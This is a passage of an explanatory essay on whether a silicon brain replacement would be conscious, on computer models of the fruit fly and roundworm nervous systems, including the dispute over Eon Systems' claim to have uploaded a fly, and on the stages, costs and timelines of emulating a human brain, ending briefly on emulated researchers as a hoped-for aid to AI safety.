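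Seth can reject the replacement argument in two ways. He can say that a neuron's relevant functions aren't computable, so a chip that only computes can't do exactly what the neuron did. If they are computable, he has to say that Joe would lose his experience without knowing it. Schwitzgebel separates these two kinds of biological naturalism in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* He calls the first view, that computers could never do what brains do, speculative, but he doesn't rule it out. He reads Godfrey-Smith as leaning toward the first view and Searle as possibly holding the second, that a machine could show all the same outward behavior and still feel nothing.

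In Scientific American (1990), Searle wrote that it might be possible to build a thinking machine out of silicon chips or even vacuum tubes, but he denied that running a program would be enough. He could therefore accept that Pylyshyn's patient stayed conscious, if the chips had the right causal powers, while denying that Moravec's patient did. But he never said what those powers were, so we can't tell from his view which chips would have them.

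Biological naturalists often point out that a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. A commenter on *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* replies that a simulated calculator really does add. These examples don't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether consciousness is more like a storm or more like addition. Kleiner objects more specifically in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living things, in which case an artificial system could have them without being alive. Seth partly agrees, since he thinks conscious AI becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things.

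There is very little evidence on this question. Everything that people confidently call conscious is alive, has a nervous system and has a long evolutionary history, so nobody can tell from these examples which of those features is essential.

### Integrated information theory

According to integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, consciousness depends on a system's physical wiring, not on whether the system is alive. Its measure, phi, is roughly how much the whole system determines its own states beyond what its parts determine separately.

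A much simplified example has two switches, A and B, each either on or off. In one device, each switch copies the other at every step. The current state of the pair fixes its next state completely, which is two bits of information. Cut the wires between them, and neither switch's state says anything about what it will do next, so the parts alone account for zero bits:

2 bits for the whole − 0 bits for the parts = 2 bits of integrated information

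In another device, each switch copies only its own previous state. The whole device again fixes two bits, but each switch accounts for one of them on its own, so the integrated information is zero. On Tononi's theory, this device is two separate things and not one system with an experience of its own.

A digital computer has much the same physical wiring whatever program it runs. Each transistor affects only a few others, and the same small set of circuits updates the numbers representing each simulated neuron in turn. Tononi and his colleague Christof Koch therefore expect a conventional computer to have almost no consciousness, even while it runs a perfect emulation of a human brain. On their view, Moravec's patient would lose nearly all consciousness during the operation, while Pylyshyn's might keep it if the chips were physically connected as the neurons had been. Supporters of the theory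 accept that a patient could lose nearly all experience and go on describing it normally, which Chalmers finds incredible. They also deny that an emulation has the brain's causal organisation merely because its program describes that organisation.

Functionalists reply that no experiment could support this. Doerig and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that any network with loops has a loop-free equivalent that gives the same outputs but has a phi of zero. Both would answer every question about their experience identically. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) makes a similar argument against functionalists. An enormous lookup table could give the same outputs as any program. The paper treats a theory as falsified if it counts the program as conscious but not the table, because the two behave identically. If a theory counts them the same, the program's inner workings are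 irrelevant to it. Functionalists who care about the difference between an emulation and a good imitation face this problem too, so they can't use this kind of argument against Tononi without damaging their own position.

There are better reasons to doubt the theory. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed in 2014 that a large, regular grid of simple logic gates, doing nothing anyone would call intelligent, could have a higher phi than a human brain. Tononi accepted the result and said such a grid would be conscious. In 2025, a consortium that included supporters of the theory published the results of testing it on 256 people. They did not find the sustained synchrony between visual areas that the theory predicted, though a leading rival also failed some of its tests. All the participants had living brains, so even a clear success would have been weak evidence about silicon. Caitlin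 Lienkaemper, one of the researchers the McGovern Institute interviewed, says the predictions of any theory of consciousness might hold for human brains but not for machines.

### Replacing old brain tissue with new

The closest real research uses living tissue. Jean Hébert, a neurobiologist, hopes to treat brain ageing by replacing the cortex with young tissue, a small piece at a time. In 2024 he joined ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds ambitious health research, to lead work on repairing the cortex. Part of his case comes from people with slow-growing brain tumours, whose language and other functions sometimes move to other areas of the brain as the tumour spreads. If surgeons worked slowly enough, the brain might likewise have time to move what it needed into the new tissue before they removed more of the old.

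In 2023, Quezada, Hébert and colleagues removed a piece of cortex from adult mice and filled the gap with cells from mouse embryos. Blood vessels grew through the graft within a week. The cells developed into several types of neuron and sent fibres to appropriate parts of the brain, and within about a month they were electrically active. Some of them responded to what the mice saw. This shows that an adult brain can connect to new cortex, but it doesn't yet show that the new cortex can take over the functions of the tissue that was removed.

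Hébert's method can't test whether silicon would be conscious, because the new neurons are alive. Seth, Searle and Tononi would all expect the patient to stay conscious, as Chalmers would. His grafts also differ from the chips in the thought experiment because each chip takes over its neuron's exact job, whereas a graft arrives without the old tissue's connections and has to learn from its neighbours. Any memory held only in the removed piece would be lost. The research could eventually show how much of a person's memory and character survives as surgeons replace the cortex, and how slowly they would have to work to preserve it. The artificial circuits that stood in for parts of a rat's brain come closer to Pylyshyn's chips, but each did one narrow job, and the rats couldn't report whether anything felt different.

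## A fruit fly brain run on a computer

Researchers have built a working computer model of the entire brain of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* from a map of its wiring. The brain has about 140,000 neurons, and the model predicts fairly well which of them respond when a fly tastes sugar or gets dust on its antennae. In March 2026, a company connected the model to a simulated body and announced that it had uploaded a fly.

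### From tissue to wiring map

The map, called FlyWire, comes from the brain of one adult female. Researchers preserved the brain chemically, cut it into about 7,000 slices around 40 nanometres thick, and photographed every slice with an electron microscope. In a single image, a branch of a neuron looks like a small blob. Software works out which blob in the next slice belongs to the same cell, and repeats this until it has traced the whole neuron. One mistake can cut off a branch or join two neurons, so people have to check and correct the results. For FlyWire, this took scientists and volunteers an estimated 33 years of working time.

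Other programs found the synapses, about 50 million, and guessed from the images which neurotransmitter each neuron releases. A neurotransmitter is a chemical that carries signals across synapses. The guess matters because the wiring alone doesn't show whether a neuron excites or inhibits its neighbours.

FlyWire's map leaves out the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord, which controls the legs and wings. Later maps include it. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes a complete map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. Researchers have also released a map of a female's brain and nerve cord, so they can begin to see how much the wiring varies from fly to fly.

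### From wiring map to running model

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built their model from the 127,400 neurons that people had finished checking in the version of FlyWire they used. They treated each one as a "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron, which adds up its inputs, gradually loses what it has added, and fires if the total reaches a threshold. Two equations describe it:

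dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

The voltage across the neuron's membrane is v, and V_rest is its value when nothing is happening. The input from other neurons is g. In the first equation, g pushes the voltage away from rest while the leak pulls it back, and T sets how slowly the voltage responds. In the second, g fades at a rate set by τ. Whenever an upstream neuron fires, g jumps by an amount w:

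w = number of synapses × 0.275 millivolts × (+1 if the upstream neuron excites, −1 if it inhibits)

When v reaches the threshold, the neuron fires and its voltage goes back to V_rest.

For example, if 100 excitatory synapses join one neuron to another, a single spike from the first adds 27.5 millivolts to g in the second. But g fades much faster than v responds, so v rises by only about 4.3 millivolts. The threshold is 7 millivolts above rest, so the second neuron doesn't fire. Two such spikes arriving together would raise v by about 8.7 millivolts and make the second neuron fire.

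The wiring supplied only some of the numbers in the model:

| Quantity | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses between each pair of neurons | Different for each pair | FlyWire's map |
| Whether a neuron excites or inhibits | One sign per neuron | The guessed neurotransmitter |
| Resting voltage | −52 millivolts | Earlier fly research |
| Firing threshold | −45 millivolts | Earlier fly research |
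| Response time of the voltage, T | 20 milliseconds | Earlier fly research |
| Fading time of the input, τ | 5 milliseconds | Earlier fly research |
| Delay before a spike has an effect | 1.8 milliseconds | Earlier fly research |
| Pause after firing | 2.2 milliseconds | Earlier fly research |
| Effect of one synapse | 0.275 millivolts | Tuned by Shiu and colleagues |
| Firing without any input | None | Assumed |

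Every neuron in the model has the same threshold and timing, whatever its shape or type. Shiu and colleagues tuned how much effect a synapse has so that strong activity in the sugar-sensing neurons would drive a particular feeding neuron at about 80% of its maximum rate. They also assumed that the neurotransmitter glutamate always inhibits, though in flies it can also excite. When they made glutamate excitatory instead, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model.

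### Tests in living flies

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with. The motor neuron MN9 lifts the proboscis's largest segment, so Shiu and colleagues could compare MN9's activity in the model with the behavior of real flies. They activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons at different rates and recorded which other neurons fired. At the highest rate, 455 fired, including MN9.

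The researchers had tuned the model to make MN9 respond to sugar, so this result doesn't prove much by itself. But tuning one number can't create the right route through 127,400 neurons. With the correct wiring, the sugar signal activated MN9 in every simulation. When the researchers randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it did so in only one of 100.

Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can trigger feeding. The model correctly predicted that all ten would respond, and that eight of them could activate MN9. It identified only three of the five types that flies need to respond normally to sugar.

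Shiu and colleagues then ran a broader test on 106 types of neuron in the fly's feeding region. They bred flies in which red light would activate one chosen type, and watched whether the light made the flies lift the proboscis. The model had predicted that 11 types would have this effect, and ten did. It had predicted that the other 95 would not, but four of them did.

The model's most impressive predictions were ones nobody would have made from the existing research. A group of taste neurons called Ir94e seemed to attract flies to low levels of salt, but in the model they suppressed feeding. When Shiu and colleagues activated these neurons in flies tasting weak sugar water, fewer flies extended the proboscis. The model also correctly predicted that bitter-sensing neurons, but not Ir94e neurons, could stop a fly from responding to strong sugar.

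To check that the model worked for more than feeding, the researchers tested it on antennal grooming, in which a fly brushes its antennae with its front legs. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, JO-CE through 103 synapses and JO-F through 78. The model predicted that only JO-CE would strongly activate that neuron, which might be hard to guess from the synapse counts alone. Recordings from flies confirmed the prediction. In the model, three inhibitory neurons cancel out the signal from JO-F, though nobody had yet tested that explanation in a fly.

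Many of the model's failures have a clear cause. In real flies, a type of neuron called Phantom inhibits other neurons and triggers feeding, perhaps by silencing a neuron that was suppressing the response. In the model, no neuron fires without input, so Phantom has nothing to silence. Another type, Usnea, seems to rely on neuropeptides, signalling molecules that the model leaves out.

### Where 91% and 95% come from

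Shiu and colleagues tested 164 of the model's predictions, and 91% agreed with the experiments. Without the test of 106 neuron types, the figure is 84%. That test was easier because most of the types have no effect on the proboscis, so a model can score well by usually predicting no effect.

Human Progress quotes a newsletter, *The Innermost Loop*, as saying that the model "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy". Shiu and colleagues don't report this figure, but it matches the result of the same test:

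(10 correct predictions of movement + 91 correct predictions of no movement) ÷ 106 = 95%

Only 14 of the 106 types made flies lift the proboscis, so predicting "no movement" every time would have been right in 92 cases, or 87%. The model did better, and it found ten of the 14. But the 95% measures only whether activating one type of neuron makes a fly lift part of its mouth, which is a very small part of motor behaviour. Shiu and colleagues do give 95% elsewhere, but for how often altered versions of the model agreed with the original, which isn't accuracy either.

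### A simulated body

Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, released a video in March 2026 of a simulated fly. It walks towards some slices of banana, stops to groom when virtual dust builds up on it, carries on, and starts to eat. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the system repeats four steps every 15 milliseconds:

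1. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons in the brain model. Food activates taste neurons, and dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model works out which other neurons fire in response.
3. Software reads the activity of a few output neurons and converts it into simple commands, such as how fast to turn.
4. Other programs, called controllers, carry out these commands by moving the body's 87 joints, which changes what the fly senses next.

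The body came from NeuroMechFly, a simulation that another group had already published. Eon's engineers adapted its walking controllers, which had learned to imitate real flies. The brain model therefore contributed much less to the video than a viewer might assume:

| Behaviour | From the brain model | From elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Turning | Activity of two types of steering neuron | The conversion into turning speed, and the steps |
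| Walking forward | Activity of one type of neuron | The conversion into speed, and the steps |
| Grooming | The response of output neurons to dust | The leg movements |
| Feeding | Activity of MN9 | The feeding movement |
| Vision | Very little effect on behaviour so far | A separate model of the visual system |

Eon Systems compares this to driving, since anyone who knows the positions of the steering wheel, accelerator and brake can predict a lot about where a car will go without simulating its engine. This works well enough for predicting the fly's path. But a real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry signals down from the brain, and a nerve cord that turns those signals into steps. A copy of the fly's nervous system would have to include both.

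Eon's engineers also chose by hand how strongly each sensation should activate the brain model and how strongly each output neuron should affect the body. They admit that these choices were somewhat arbitrary. If a simulated fly turned too slowly to reach the food, a badly chosen setting could be the cause, even if the wiring was good.

### Whether Eon uploaded a fly

Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of Eon, presented the work as a complete brain emulation connected to a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* pointed out that Eon had released code for the 2024 brain model but had not published the new part, the connection to the body. Other researchers therefore couldn't check how much the fly's wiring contributed.

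Two weeks later, Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her colleagues posted a study of a "digital sphinx". They connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly body and used machine learning to train the link between them. The fly walked, though nothing in its "brain" came from a fly. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at Janelia, who thinks any random network connected to the body this way might produce a walking fly.

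The comparison isn't exact. The Transmitter reports that Eon also used deep reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, whereas Eon says its controllers learned by imitation and its engineers set links by hand. Either way, training produced the walking. Turaga's objection is weaker against the 2024 feeding results, because random wiring almost never carried the sugar signal to MN9. Eon could answer him by running its simulated fly with shuffled wiring and publishing how often it still groomed and found food.

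Shiu accepts much of the criticism. He told The Transmitter that the simulation was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. The wording affects what people think the company has made. In *Researchers simulate an entire fly brain on a laptop*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, one reader leaned towards thinking that the simulated fly deserved moral consideration, but became much less confident after reading Eon's technical account.

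"Upload" also implies that something of the individual fly survived, which none of the tests checked. The female fly whose brain was mapped was dead, so researchers had to test the model against other flies. The model's successes therefore reflect wiring that flies share. If the mapped fly had learned to avoid a particular smell, nobody has shown that the model would avoid it too.

### The minimum for an emulation

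Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website for their report, list what a model needs to count as a "minimal brain emulation". The list doesn't mention plasticity, the capacity of connections to change, or neuromodulation, the effect of chemicals that alter how whole groups of neurons behave. The full report grades models on both. Shiu's model compares as follows:

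| Feature | Minimum on the website | Shiu's model | Meets it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | Accurate map of synapses | FlyWire's map, without direct electrical connections | Mostly |
| Share of neurons | About all | 127,400 of about 140,000, or 91% | Depends on the threshold |
| Cell types | A variety | Excitatory and inhibitory only | No |
| Plasticity | None stated | None | Not required |
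| Neuron detail | At least single-point neurons | Single-point neurons | Yes |
| Neuromodulation | None stated | None | Not required |
| Timing | Fast enough for spikes | Fast enough for spikes | Yes |

A single-point neuron has one voltage for the whole cell, instead of separate voltages along its branches. The model includes a large enough share of the neurons to meet the full report's 90% threshold for a whole brain, but not the website's 95% threshold.

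The model most clearly falls short on cell types. Researchers have sorted the neurons in FlyWire into more than 8,000 types, but the model distinguishes them only by their connections and by whether they excite or inhibit other neurons. On a strict reading of the standards, it isn't even a minimal emulation. It also can't learn or get hungry. Shiu co-wrote the report that set these standards, and the report's website discloses that he owns shares in Eon.

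### The worm with 302 neurons

The fly's wiring map is recent, but researchers have had one for the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* since 1986. The worm is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. Researchers spent 15 years tracing them, much of that time with coloured pens on printed images, and combined parts of several worms into one map. After 40 years, nobody has built a complete emulation of the worm, and critics of brain emulation often ask why anyone should expect to succeed with a larger brain.

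Part of the answer is that the worm's wiring is a poorer guide to its activity than its small number of neurons suggests. Many of its neurons vary their voltage smoothly instead of firing spikes, so a rule based on a firing threshold doesn't suit them. They also communicate through hundreds of neuropeptides, which can drift to neurons that have no synapse with the sender. In 2023, Randi and colleagues activated the worm's neurons one at a time and measured the effect across 23,433 pairs. Signals often travelled differently from what the wiring predicted, as Zanichelli and colleagues note.

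Researchers also lack most of the numbers for the equations. They can measure the electrical properties of a worm neuron with a fine glass probe, but only in one or a few cells at a time, and only after cutting open and immobilising the worm. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, had to estimate many values from other animals. A freely moving worm bends and stretches, which makes its neurons hard to follow under a microscope. One of the best studies recorded about 150 neurons in the head, fewer than twice a second, for 16 minutes per worm. Even two genetically identical worms of the same age can differ in 40 to 50% of their synaptic connections, so data from different worms may not be compatible.

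Worm modellers have still made progress with BAAIWorm, a 2024 model that simulates 136 neurons in much more detail than Shiu's model, with many compartments in each cell. It also sends information from the body and its surroundings back to the brain. The simulated worm crawls towards food in a realistic zigzag, but it does little else that a real worm does. The model's builders also adjusted the connection strengths until its activity resembled recordings from real worms.

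The fly model looks more successful partly because its task was narrower. Shiu and colleagues asked which neurons would activate which others in two well-studied reflexes that depend mostly on fast signals across synapses. Worm modellers have tried to reproduce whole behaviours, where the missing chemistry matters more. A fly model that had to reproduce hunger, learning and mate choice would probably run into many of the same problems.

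*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) names experimental data as the main barrier to brain emulation, ahead of computers and algorithms. It suggests that models of brains with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, and that such a project could cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The most useful data would come from recording an animal's brain activity and then mapping the same brain, so that modellers could check whether its wiring accounts for the recorded activity. Google researchers have released an early dataset of this kind from a zebrafish larva, which is transparent enough for a microscope to record most of its roughly 100,000 neurons while it is alive. Recordings that cover most of the larva's brain usually capture only a few images a second, which is too slow to show individual spikes.

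## A human brain scanned and run on a computer

Scan-and-copy would do with a human brain roughly what researchers have done with a fruit fly's, but a human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons. The human model would also have to reproduce one particular brain, including its memories, whereas the fly model only had to respond as flies generally do.

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 report was the first detailed roadmap for this. Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed the progress since then, and estimated that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. The work divides into six stages:

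| Stage | Main method | Main unsolved problem |
|---|---|---|
| Preserving the brain | Chemicals pumped through the blood vessels | Starting within minutes of death, and knowing whether memories survive |
| Imaging it | Electron or expansion microscopy | Covering a whole human brain |
| Tracing the neurons | AI, with proofreaders or protein barcodes | Errors that build up along each neuron |
| Working out how each neuron behaves | Rules that predict function from structure | No recordings of the person's own neurons |
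| Running the model | Large clusters of AI chips | Not knowing how much detail it needs |
| Giving it a body | Physics simulation | Not knowing how much of the body's chemistry matters |

### Preserving the brain

Brain tissue starts to deteriorate within minutes of the heart stopping. Small blood vessels can also become blocked, which keeps preservatives out of parts of the brain. Researchers who pumped solutions through the brains of 77 body donors found it hard to get consistently good results.

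The leading method is aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, which Lifeboat Foundation's *Ultrastructural preservation of a whole large mammal brain* describes as a combination of chemical fixation, cryoprotectants and controlled cooling. Aldehydes bind the proteins together and hold every cell in place. Cryoprotectants work like antifreeze, so technicians can cool the brain without ice crystals tearing it. The chemicals kill any cells that are still alive, so nobody could revive the brain by warming it.

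Nectome, the start-up that Altman signed up with, has tried to turn this into a service since 2018. Its original plan, according to Fortune (2018), was to connect terminally ill customers to life support, anaesthetise them and pump in the chemicals, which would have killed them. Twenty-five customers paid $10,000 each.

Its new protocol begins after death. *Huge leap for brain preservation* describes how Wróbel and his team tested it on pigs. About ten minutes after cardiac arrest, they put a tube into the heart, flushed out the blood and pumped in the preservatives. Hoodline's *Portland Brain Freezing Startup Plots Leap From Pig to People* (2026) reports that the limit for starting treatment was roughly 14 minutes, and that brains treated closer to 18 minutes showed clear cell damage. The team has posted these results as a preprint, which other scientists have not yet formally reviewed.

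Nectome plans to invite terminally ill volunteers to Oregon, where doctors can legally help them die, so that its staff can start preserving the brain as soon as a doctor confirms death. Preservation must start within 14 minutes, which is not possible after most other deaths. Oregon allows assisted dying only for people who can still make their own medical decisions, which excludes most people with advanced dementia.

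In *Less Dead*, Nectome claims to preserve every synapse in enough detail to keep long-term memories, according to current neuroscience. Nobody has ever read a memory from a preserved brain, so the claim rests on anatomy and a theory of memory. Future Timeline (2026) contrasts the pig study with a 2025 experiment in which another team revived electrical activity in frozen mouse brain tissue. That team preserved function, but only in a small sample. Nectome preserved the structure of a whole brain, but nobody has yet preserved both structure and function in one.

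In 2025, Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues published a survey of 312 neuroscientists about how the brain stores memories. About 70% agreed that the brain maintains long-term memories mainly through the connections between neurons and the strengths of those connections. The median estimate was about 40% for the chance that someone could, in principle, extract any long-term memories from a static snapshot of a brain's structure, and about the same for the chance that a preserved brain could, in principle, yield a working emulation. These answers are compatible because a synapse's strength may matter for memory without being fully visible in dead tissue. People already interested in the subject may have been more willing to take part.

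Zeleznikow-Johnston's team later surveyed doctors. epocrates' *1 in 4 doctors say brain preservation after death could work* (2026) reports that most of them would accommodate a patient who wanted preservation, within current standards of care. Their willingness helps predict whether patients could get the procedure. But few doctors study how the brain stores memories, so the opinion of the one in four who say preservation could work is weak evidence that it would.

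### Imaging it

Axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, can be as thin as 50 nanometres. To follow them and find their synapses, researchers want image points, or voxels, that measure 10 to 20 nanometres on each side. Zanichelli and colleagues compare a human brain scanned at this resolution to a map of the whole Earth about ten times as sharp as the best satellite images.

Electron microscopes can easily see this much detail, but they are slow. The fastest use 91 beams at once and record up to about 200 million voxels a second, allowing for downtime. At 10 nanometres, a brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres contains 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels:

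1.2 × 10²¹ voxels ÷ 200 million a second = 6 × 10¹² seconds, or about 190,000 years

Finishing in ten years would therefore take 19,000 microscopes running day and night. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of 30,000 and say an advanced machine costs between $0.5 million and $10 million.

At two bytes a voxel, the images would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes. A zettabyte is a billion terabytes, and the world's digital storage totaled an estimated 16 zettabytes in 2025. One compression method shrinks such images 128-fold without harming the later tracing. It would reduce the total to about 16 to 22 exabytes (thousandths of a zettabyte), which a large technology company could store.

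The largest human sample imaged this finely is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of a brain. It came from the temporal cortex of a patient having surgery for epilepsy, and its images took up 1.4 petabytes (1,400 terabytes).

Expansion microscopy enlarges tissue so that an ordinary light microscope can show details that were too small before. Researchers soak a slice in a gel that swells in water and pulls the molecules apart evenly. In 2025, Tavakoli and colleagues enlarged mouse brain tissue about 16-fold and traced its neurons about as accurately as others do with electron microscopes. They could also use coloured labels to show particular proteins, which electron microscopes mostly can't do.

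Their microscope took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. At that speed, imaging a whole human brain with one microscope would take about 900,000 years. Some light microscopes record voxels more than 50 times as fast, but not yet at a fine enough resolution. Nobody has expanded anything close to a whole human brain. Technicians would first have to cut the brain into slabs about a millimetre thick, and losing any tissue at a cut could sever thousands of axons.

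### Tracing the neurons

A one-millimetre stretch of axon runs through 50,000 images if they are 20 nanometres apart. Suppose that software follows it correctly from one image to the next 99.999% of the time. The chance that it gets the whole millimetre right is:

0.99999⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 61%

Some axons run from the brain far down the spinal cord, so people have to correct the software's work. For the human sample, experts spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected, and the original release included only 104 finished cells out of about 16,000. A neuron from the mouse cortex can take 40 hours.

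Google's PATHFINDER, an AI tracing system from 2025, reportedly makes proofreading 84 times as fast on high-quality images. That would reduce the time per neuron from 40 hours to about half an hour. At that speed, proofreading the 16 billion neurons of the human cortex would still take almost four million working years, so the software has to improve much more.

Protein barcodes might avoid much of this work. Researchers use viruses to give each neuron a random combination of marker proteins, then stain the proteins in different colours. If fragments on either side of a gap carry the same combination, they probably belong to the same cell. E11 Bio, a research non-profit, used 18 proteins in a piece of mouse brain and made automatic tracing eight times as accurate.

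Twenty-five proteins, each either present or absent, give about 34 million combinations, or barcodes. Thousands of human neurons would share each barcode, but they would usually be far apart. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that only about ten million neurons would have the same barcode as a neuron they share a synapse with. Getting the proteins into the cells is harder, because the virus they cite reaches only 5 to 20% of brain cells from the bloodstream. Neurons also have to be alive to make the proteins, so a person would need gene therapy throughout the brain before dying, and people already in storage could not benefit.

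### What a complete map might cost

The first worm map cost about $16,500 a neuron in today's money, and recent projects on larval zebrafish cost roughly $100. At the zebrafish price, a human map would cost:

86 billion neurons × $100 = $8.6 trillion

This assumes that a human neuron costs as much to prepare, image, trace and check as a young fish's, and that prices stop falling. Both assumptions are probably wrong. Human cortical neurons are larger and have more complex branches, and proofreading alone has cost about $400 for one mouse cortical neuron. But 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are tiny cells with only a few inputs, so they should cost less.

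Mapping a human brain could become much cheaper. In 2023, a Wellcome Trust report estimated that proofreading a mouse brain would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons, who worked on the 2025 report, argues in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that expansion microscopy, barcodes and PATHFINDER could now map the whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. A mouse has 70 million neurons, so this is about $1.40 per neuron, and a human map at the same rate would cost about $120 billion. Scaling by volume instead would double the human estimate, because the human brain is about 2,400 times as large as a mouse's but has only about 1,200 times as many neurons. Schons' figure and the human estimates based on it depend on combining three methods, which nobody has yet done on a whole mammalian brain.

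### Working out how each neuron behaves

A complete map would show which neurons connect, but not everything the connections do. Dopamine, for example, makes some neurons more likely to fire and others less likely, depending on which receptors they have, and an electron microscope can't tell these receptors apart. It also can't count the ion channels, the tiny pores that shape a neuron's electrical response. Modellers could guess the missing numbers and adjust them until the model matched some recorded activity, but many different sets of numbers can produce the same activity, and a model with the wrong set might fail in a new situation.

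The structure of a brain offers some clues to how it works. In 2021, Holler and colleagues measured the signals between neurons in slices of mouse cortex, examined the same synapses under an electron microscope, and found that larger synapses were reliably stronger. Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to work out many more such rules in worms, flies and fish, whose brains are small enough to record and then map in the same animal. Modellers would then apply the rules to mammals.

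Emulating a person would probably have to depend on rules from other brains, because human neurons can only be recorded in small numbers. Neuropixels, a probe that surgeons can insert during an operation, has recorded about 100 human neurons at a time, usually for 10 to 20 minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues think it may never be possible to record every neuron in a human brain. Nobody knows how well a rule that works in a fish would work in a human cortex.

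Learning is another problem. Most existing models keep the strength of every connection fixed. A human emulation built this way might hold a sensible conversation for a few minutes, but it would form no lasting memories. Such an emulation of the lawyer could discuss a contract but would not remember seeing it an hour later.

To fix this, researchers need to know how synapses change over hours, days and years. They can't watch these changes at full resolution, because imaging a synapse in that much detail destroys it. Small errors could matter a great deal, since antidepressants and lack of sleep change the brain's chemistry only slightly yet can alter mood and memory. An emulation with slightly wrong rules for learning might start as a good copy and gradually develop a different temperament.

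### Running the model

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that each neuron in a mouse model needs 0.3 to 4 million calculations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. The lower figures are for single-point neurons, like those in the fly model, and the higher ones are for neurons with five compartments. With the same figures, a human brain needs:

86 billion neurons × 0.3 to 4 million calculations a second = 0.03 to 0.3 exaFLOP/s

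86 billion neurons × 15 to 30 kilobytes = 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes

El Capitan, an American supercomputer, can do 1.74 exaFLOP/s (1.74 billion billion calculations a second) and has 5.4 petabytes of memory. By these figures, it could already run the model at human speed.

The estimate assumes that human neurons cost no more to run than mouse neurons. It leaves out long-term learning, hormones and the brain's non-neuronal cells. It also comes close to the cost of the neurons alone. The human brain has roughly 170 trillion synapses, and a simple program would update every one of them 10,000 times a second, with about eight calculations each time:

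170 trillion synapses × 8 calculations × 10,000 updates a second = 14 exaFLOP/s

That is about 40 times the upper estimate. Programmers could avoid most of this work by updating a synapse only when a spike arrives, but software for doing so on ordinary AI chips is still immature.

The greatest uncertainty is how much biological detail a faithful emulation needs. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap gave a range from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ calculations a second, depending on the level of detail. Today's supercomputers can easily reach the first figure, but the second would take more than 500 billion supercomputers like El Capitan.

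Moving data between chips may also be harder than the calculations. Over the past two decades, chips' processing power has grown about threefold every two years, while the speed of the links between them has grown only 1.4-fold every two years. Researchers at Fudan University in China have already run a model with 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics chips. At its slowest, it needed two hours to simulate one minute. They extrapolated the model's wiring from brain scans of one member of the team. The scans were far too coarse to show a single cell, so the run tested the computers much more than emulation.

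### Giving it a body

An emulated brain would need something to see, hear and act on. Physics programs can already simulate bones, muscles and contact with objects, which might be enough for a basic virtual body. Zanichelli and colleagues leave open whether the body must resemble the original. People learn to move with limbs of a particular length and weight, so an emulation in a standard body might be clumsy. Hormones and other chemicals from the body also affect mood and motivation. But people who lose a limb or receive a cochlear implant remain recognisably themselves.

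The emulated lawyer could probably read contracts without an accurate copy of her legs. It is much less clear whether she would judge the contracts' risks as she used to without adrenaline, hunger or tiredness.

It would also be hard to tell whether the whole process had worked, because there would be no complete recording of her living brain to compare with the model. Her friends could test her memory by asking about an old holiday, but a fault in how she learned or controlled her temper might take months to appear.

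### Whether emulation or superhuman AI comes first

Sandberg and Bostrom thought in 2008 that human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century, provided models of neurons' electrical behaviour were detailed enough. Schons found the idea absurd in 2023 but now thinks a human emulation is likely "in the next few decades". The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, gave a similar forecast in May 2026 and reported that scientists expect complete emulations of a fruit fly and a larval zebrafish in three to eight years.

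The neuroscientists in Zeleznikow-Johnston's survey were much less optimistic, with median dates of about 2045 for the worm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. Some of the disagreement may be about what counts as success, since a fly model that predicts many behaviours is easier to build than one that learns as a fly does. The people giving the earlier dates know the latest methods best, but they have chosen to work on emulation and may be too hopeful about it.

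Even optimists expect human brain emulation to take decades, and AI is improving much faster. According to a 2026 memo on emulation and AI safety, which draws mainly on the 2025 report's figures, AI should reach general human-level ability within 20 years and probably within five to ten. Superhuman AI will very probably come before emulation unless governments stop AI development or spend on emulation at the scale that companies now spend on AI.

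### Emulated humans as a safety measure

Some people hope that emulated humans could make the arrival of superhuman AI less dangerous. They have three main uses in mind:

1. Engineers could copy a few trustworthy researchers many times and speed them up, so that they could work on safety and supervise AI systems.
2. They could gradually enhance an emulated person into a superintelligence that kept human motives.
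3. They could study an emulation as a working example of human values, and build AI to match.

Schons began his research with this kind of hope, but he is less certain of it now because AI is advancing so quickly. According to the 2026 memo, each of the three uses is weak.

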